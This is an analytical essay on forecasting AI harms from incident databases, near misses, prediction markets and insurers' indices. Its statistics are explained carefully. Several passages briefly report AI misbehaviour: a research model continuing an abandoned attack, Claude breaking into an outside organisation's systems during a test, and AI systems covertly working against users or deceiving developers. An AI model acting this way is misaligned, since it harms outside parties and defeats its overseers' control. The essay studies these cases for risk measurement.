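Near misses and actual harms plausibly share causes in some narrow types of failure. For example, the same software fault can produce an invented legal citation that a colleague catches and one that reaches a court. But the number of intercepted voice-cloning scams does not help predict how often a recruitment system rejects qualified candidates. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks from advanced models depend on context and may become apparent only after release. A new kind of harm could therefore appear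 before anyone has recorded a near miss of that kind.

In fraud and hacking, the biggest obstacle to predicting harm from near misses is that adversaries adapt. If a bank clerk blocks a transfer to a scammer, the scammer may change the story, target another bank or tell victims to lie to staff. Unlike a generator, which does not become more likely to fail because an operator repaired it last month, a scam can become more likely to succeed because earlier attempts failed, so last year's ratio of near misses to harms may be badly out of date.

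AI researchers can repeat some near misses, which gives them an advantage over the older industries, where nobody can restart a nuclear plant from the middle of an emergency to see whether it melts down the second time. When Anthropic reran the attack that its research model had abandoned, the model usually continued.

Such reruns could help estimate the probability of harm, which AI databases lack. Suppose a model continues an attack in 60% of reruns and the target's defences would fail 10% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance of harm is 6%, so 100 similar events should produce about six harms. The reruns measure only how often the model continues. Estimating the failure rate requires knowledge of the target's defences, and a rerun can't show whether a person would have noticed the attack in time.

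## What can be forecast from incident counts

A forecast based on an incident count is a forecast of how many entries a database will hold. To forecast harm, a forecaster must also estimate how much people will use AI, how often it will hurt them, and what share of those events will be recorded in the database. Most published forecasts omit at least one of these estimates.

### Forecasts and growth claims

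In June 2023 Surfshark, a privacy software company, counted 91 incidents for 2022 in the AIID, which covers harms and near harms. The count for 2023 had passed half that number by May, so Surfshark expected growth to continue, but it didn't forecast a number. Stanford HAI's first count for 2023 was 123, so the forecast was right. But totals in a young database tend to rise as more people contribute to it, which makes growth easy to forecast correctly.

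Press reports can give a database editor's comments more authority than the records support. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline said that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The post was an editor's informal reading of the records, though it may well have been right about fraud.

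Some forecasting platforms ask about database totals directly. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked the public to predict AIM's total for healthcare, drugs and biotechnology from February to May 2026. AIM had 59 entries for those months in 2024 and 103 in 2025, a rise of 75%. The same rise in 2026 would have given about 180. On the question's opening day, forecasters put a 72.5% chance on a total between 105 and 134, and only 2% on 165 or more.

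Forecasters had good reason to expect slower growth. The OECD replaced AIM's classifier in November 2024, between the two earlier periods, so some of the 75% increase could reflect the new method. The question resolves on AIM's chart, which makes the answer easy to check. But a warning about a future medical chatbot adds as much to that chart as an injury to a patient, so an accurate forecaster would have shown skill at predicting AIM's counts and not necessarily harm to patients.

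A prediction market listed on Mantic uses a much narrower rule. It resolves yes if an AI system acting outside human control causes at least $100 million in damage, with public documentation by 31 December 2026. The AIID and the MIT tracker are among the sources that can be used to resolve it. The market's background text cites the 56.4% growth in AIID incidents in 2024, but much of the AIID's total consists of scams and deepfakes, which the market excludes as human misuse. The growth rate is therefore almost no help in predicting the outcome.

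Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In January 2025 its forecasters collectively gave such an event an 80% chance. If such disasters occurred at a constant rate, that would mean about one every four years. The question does not depend on any database's total, so late entries and duplicate records can't affect it. However, a single outcome will be weak evidence of the forecasters' skill, because a disaster in 2029 would be consistent with an estimate of either 50% or 95%.

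Counts from social media also depend on how many people post. *Scheming in the wild* collects posts on X about AI systems that covertly work against their users. A trend in those posts could help predict how many will appear next month. But if a popular new coding agent doubled the number of people who post about such behaviour, the count could double even if the agents behaved as before. Company logs would be the natural check, because they also cover users who never post. Posts appear within hours, which makes these counts useful for spotting a new type of misbehaviour, but they are less suited to estimating how common it is.

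### The insurers' index

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* comes closer to forecasting harm because it measures incidents relative to use, an approach modeled on the road-safety measure of deaths per mile driven. Its incident index divides each of four series by its 2023 value, so that they all start at 1, and then averages them. The series are AIID records on generative AI, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. A second index combines measures of use in the same way, including chatbot users, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, with double weight on spending.

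By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.8 and the use index at 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about a fifth of their 2023 level. The size of the drop depends heavily on the denominator. Business spending alone grew 25-fold, and AIID incidents per unit of that spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level.

The blueprint draws a conclusion about direction and does not forecast a number, but its figures can be carried forward to show what an insurer could get wrong. Each year, on average, use grew about 4.4-fold and incidents per use fell by 56%. Another year like that would multiply incidents by 4.4 × 0.44, or about 1.9, so claims could nearly double even as the technology became safer per use. Insurers also need to know the cost of each incident, and the blueprint describes the worst cases as getting worse, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.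 If the average loss also rose by half, total losses would be 2.9 times as high.

These are illustrations, because three annual figures are too few to establish a trend and some of the company series lack data for 2023. One of the 45 recalculations, which left only company figures in the incident index, put incidents in 2025 at 146 times their 2023 level. The blueprint rightly treats that result as an artefact of the missing data. They can first be properly checked when all the series have figures for 2026.

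According to the blueprint, insurers probably can't rely on past losses for long. The length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so it grows about eightfold during a one-year policy. The blueprint recommends using performance test scores to help set prices, since insurers can test current systems but have claims data only for older ones.

### A projection from the AIID

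The AIID's total rose 55%, from 233 for 2024 to 362 for 2025. Another 55% rise would give about 562 for 2026. If late entries had raised the 2024 total to, say, 280 and left 2025 at 362, growth would be 29% and the projection for 2026 would be about 468. For 2030, the higher rate would give about 3,280 incidents and the lower one about 1,310.

Late entries have changed the 2025 total too. Of the 148 records in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, 91 are dated 2026, 41 are dated 2025, 12 are older and four are undated. Those 41 alone would raise the 2025 total from 362 to 403, unless editors also removed or re-dated some records. Growth from 280 in 2024 to 403 in 2025 is 44%, and the same growth rate gives a projection of about 580 for 2026. That is a forecast of the total after editors have had months to add late entries, so it should not be compared with the first count for 2026.

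The same simple method can be tried on earlier years, using the growth rates Stanford HAI published at the time:

| Forecast for | Latest count | Growth carried forward | Forecast | First count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 | 32.3% | 163 | 233 | 30% too low |
| 2025 | 233 | 56.4% | 364 | 362 | Less than 1% too high |
| 2026 | 362 | 55% | 562 | Not yet published | Unknown |

The forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, but only by luck. It used a growth rate of 56.4%, which was too low because late entries had raised the 2023 total. Comparing each year's first count gives growth of 89%, and carrying that forward would have given 441 incidents, 22% too many. Growth slowed in 2025, which nobody had predicted, and the slowdown roughly matched the error in the 56.4% rate.

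### What the 2026 records suggest

The AI Incident Database's record numbers are a poor guide to how many incidents happened in 2026. The newest record was number 1361 at the end of January and number 1697 on the database's front page of 21 September. By early December, its page on chatbot developers listed record 1783, about the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon in April. Editors had therefore added at least 422 records since the end of January, but many of them describe events from before 2026. Two of September's additions concern a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022 and a knife attack in Zürich in 2024.

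The share of new records that describe events from the current year can be used to estimate roughly how many incidents happened in 2026. From May to July, 63% of the records with a date described events in 2026. The share in 2025 may have been as high as 83%, since editors added at least 434 records in about a year and Stanford HAI counted 362 incidents for 2025. Applying these shares to the 422 records gives roughly 270 to 350 incidents in 2026 so far.

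The first full-year count will probably fall short of both 562 and 468. From February to 21 September, editors added records at a pace of about 525 a year. At that pace, the count could not reach 562 even if every new record described an event in 2026. If 2026 events make up the same share of new records as before, the count would be between about 330 and 440. Editors could still add records faster, or concentrate on recent events, before Stanford HAI takes its next count.

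A result in that range would be anywhere from 9% below to 21% above the first count for 2025. It would not show that harm had levelled off, because the total also depends on how many cases the editors have time to process. McGregor, who runs the organisation behind the AIID, said of AI misuse that "we are approaching an infinity" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk to a workshop at the US standards agency NIST. If there are far more cases than a small team can enter, the annual count mostly measures the team's capacity, and the number of editors it plans to hire would be a better basis for forecasting the count.

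### What each rule can forecast

Chance affects small counts proportionally much more than large ones. If events happen independently, a count of *n* typically varies by about the square root of *n*, which is 19 (5%) for the AIID's 362 incidents and about 5 (19%) for a year with 29 severe incidents. Real counts vary more because events and editors' searches come in clusters, such as the 15 records about Kosovo added between May and July 2026.

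| Rule | What it can forecast | How soon it shows a change | Noise | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | Publicly known harms of one kind; actual harm, if exposure and the share recorded are known | After months, since lawsuits and inquiries take time | Low for large totals, high for a single kind of harm | Press attention, late entries, editors' capacity |
| Harm and near misses | Harm of the same kind, if the chance of each near miss causing harm is known | Sooner, if people report close calls | Lower than for harm alone | Willingness to report, new safeguards, a changing mix of events |
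| Hazards included | The volume and topics of news about AI risk | Within days | Low for AIM's monthly totals | News cycles, vague warnings, one story entered several times |
| Test failures included | Failures on the same test; possible faults in coming products | Often before release | Low with many independent runs | The number and difficulty of tests, missing safeguards, companies that do not search |
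| Severe events only | The rate of grave harm over several years | After years | Very high | Small numbers, inconsistent severity ratings |

The best starting point for forecasting next year's harm is usually a count of only those events of one kind that caused harm, provided somebody can estimate exposure. Adding near misses gives forecasters more events to work with and may give earlier warning. But if forecasters add them to the same total, they need to know how many there were, because the chance that a near miss ends in harm varies greatly from one kind of near miss to another.

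Counts that include hazards show changes soonest. The OECD's monitor (AIM) held about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,565 by early December. It grew by about 25 entries a day over that period, up from 20 a day between the end of February and mid-September. AIM can show this kind of acceleration within weeks, but the total alone can't show whether harms, warnings or the reprocessing of old articles caused it.

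Severe events matter most and are the hardest to forecast from counts. The MIT tracker lists 10 incidents in 2023 and 29 in 2024 as having a high impact on national security. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this increase, but the AIID's total also grew by 56% that year. If severe cases had grown at the same pace, a split at least this uneven between the two years would still have occurred about 6% of the time. That is weak evidence that severe cases became a larger share of the total, especially since human experts agree so poorly on severity.

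When the data are too sparse to forecast a number, a forecaster can predict a phase instead. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows this idea from epidemic control and defines six phases, in order: "no evidenced occurrence", rare cases, rapid expansion, a persistent high level, a persistent but controlled level, and rare, controlled cases. The forecast gives the probability that a type of incident will stay in its current phase or move to another. In one invented example, a rare type of incident has a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of expanding rapidly.

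The researchers tried forecasting phases using 75 self-driving incidents spread over 128 months, 57% of which had no incidents. They concluded that statistical models were inadequate on their own, and that experts should decide the phase with the models' help. A phase forecast is less precise than a count, but it suits a regulator who has to choose between watching a problem and ordering audits. Experts may disagree about where one phase ends, so they need to write down the thresholds before they see the next year's data.

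### Making a forecast that others can check

The counting rule behind a forecast has to stay fixed until somebody checks the result. If the AIID moved its near harms into a hazard category next year, a forecast of the total made under the old rule could fail even if the forecaster had predicted every event correctly. But rules can become outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification by technical method written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". The practical solution is to publish counts under both the old and new rules until the open forecasts have been settled.

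Counting each type of incident separately makes it easier to see what a forecast assumes. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to MIT. Suppose 181 of the AIID's 362 incidents involve such systems and double each year, while the other 181 stay level. The total rises by 50% in the first year, to 543. In the second year it rises by 67%, to 905, because the growing group now makes up more of the total. Applying 50% again would give only 815. McGregor advised the NIST workshop to be specific about incident types, which would avoid this error.

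Correcting for late entry requires knowing when editors added each record. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a chart of "reporting lag", which measures only the time from an event to its first published report. In the Kansas case, a television station reported the arrest in October 2022, so the reporting lag may have been short, but the record entered the database almost four years later. Comparing downloaded copies of the database from different dates would capture the whole delay.

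The correction should also depend on how recent the year is. Between May and July 2026, editors added 41 records for 2025, equal to 11% of its first count, but only four for 2024, or 2%. Multiplying both counts by the same factor would distort the growth between them. Armed conflict databases have the same problem. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) analysed reporting delays for events in Africa and warned that the delays can bias short-term forecasts.

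Readers can find out why a forecast was wrong if it includes an estimate of exposure. Suppose a company expects its robots to work two million hours and cause five injuries per million hours, so it forecasts 10 injuries, but 20 occur. If the robots worked four million hours, the company predicted the injury rate correctly but underestimated use. If they worked two million hours, the injury rate was twice what the company expected.

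Finally, the forecaster has to decide in advance how the question will resolve. A usable question might be "How many incidents with a date in 2027 will the AIID's first downloadable copy after 1 February 2028 contain?" The forecaster should also specify how to resolve it if the editors merge records or change their guide before then. The market on Mantic would resolve to "no" if an AI system caused $200 million in damage on 20 December and the company disclosed it in January, even though the event happened before the deadline. A separate deadline for documentation, several months later, would prevent this.

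### Harms that have not happened yet

A forecast based on past incidents assumes that the future will contain the same kinds of events, so even an exact forecast of the AIID's total would not warn of a new kind. At the start of 2026, for example, no database had a record of Claude breaking into an outside organisation's systems during a test. The first known case happened that January, and Anthropic did not find it until September.

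A count of zero is also weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. If a type of disaster struck at random once every two years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the six years the AIID has existed. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats all six years as equally informative. Years before a dangerous ability existed are no guide to what will happen once many people can use it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* warns readers to treat its phase of "no evidenced occurrence" as an absence of evidence.

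Failures that hit many users at once are especially hard to see in past counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of a serious AI failure. If the failures are independent, about 10 businesses will have one each year, and a few years of records will give a good estimate of the rate. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, which has a 1% chance a year of a defect that causes a failure at every business. The average is still 10 failures a year, but five years have a 95% chance of passing without any. An insurer that relied on those five years would set its prices far too low.

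The main reply is that precursors can give warning before harm occurs. California's reporting law relies partly on this idea, since developers must sometimes report that a model deceived them even if nobody was hurt. If such reports became more frequent relative to use, regulators would have grounds to act before an injury. Where engineers know what else must go wrong before harm occurs, as in nuclear plants, they can also use precursors to roughly estimate its probability.

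This reply is convincing for known routes to harm but much weaker for routes that nobody has thought to test. A shared defect may also cause no smaller incidents before it affects everyone. For those cases, the insurance blueprint recommends catastrophe models, which start from a possible disaster and work out how it could spread and what it would cost. These models help an insurer decide how much money to keep in reserve, but their probability estimate for a disaster that has never happened still depends largely on expert judgement.
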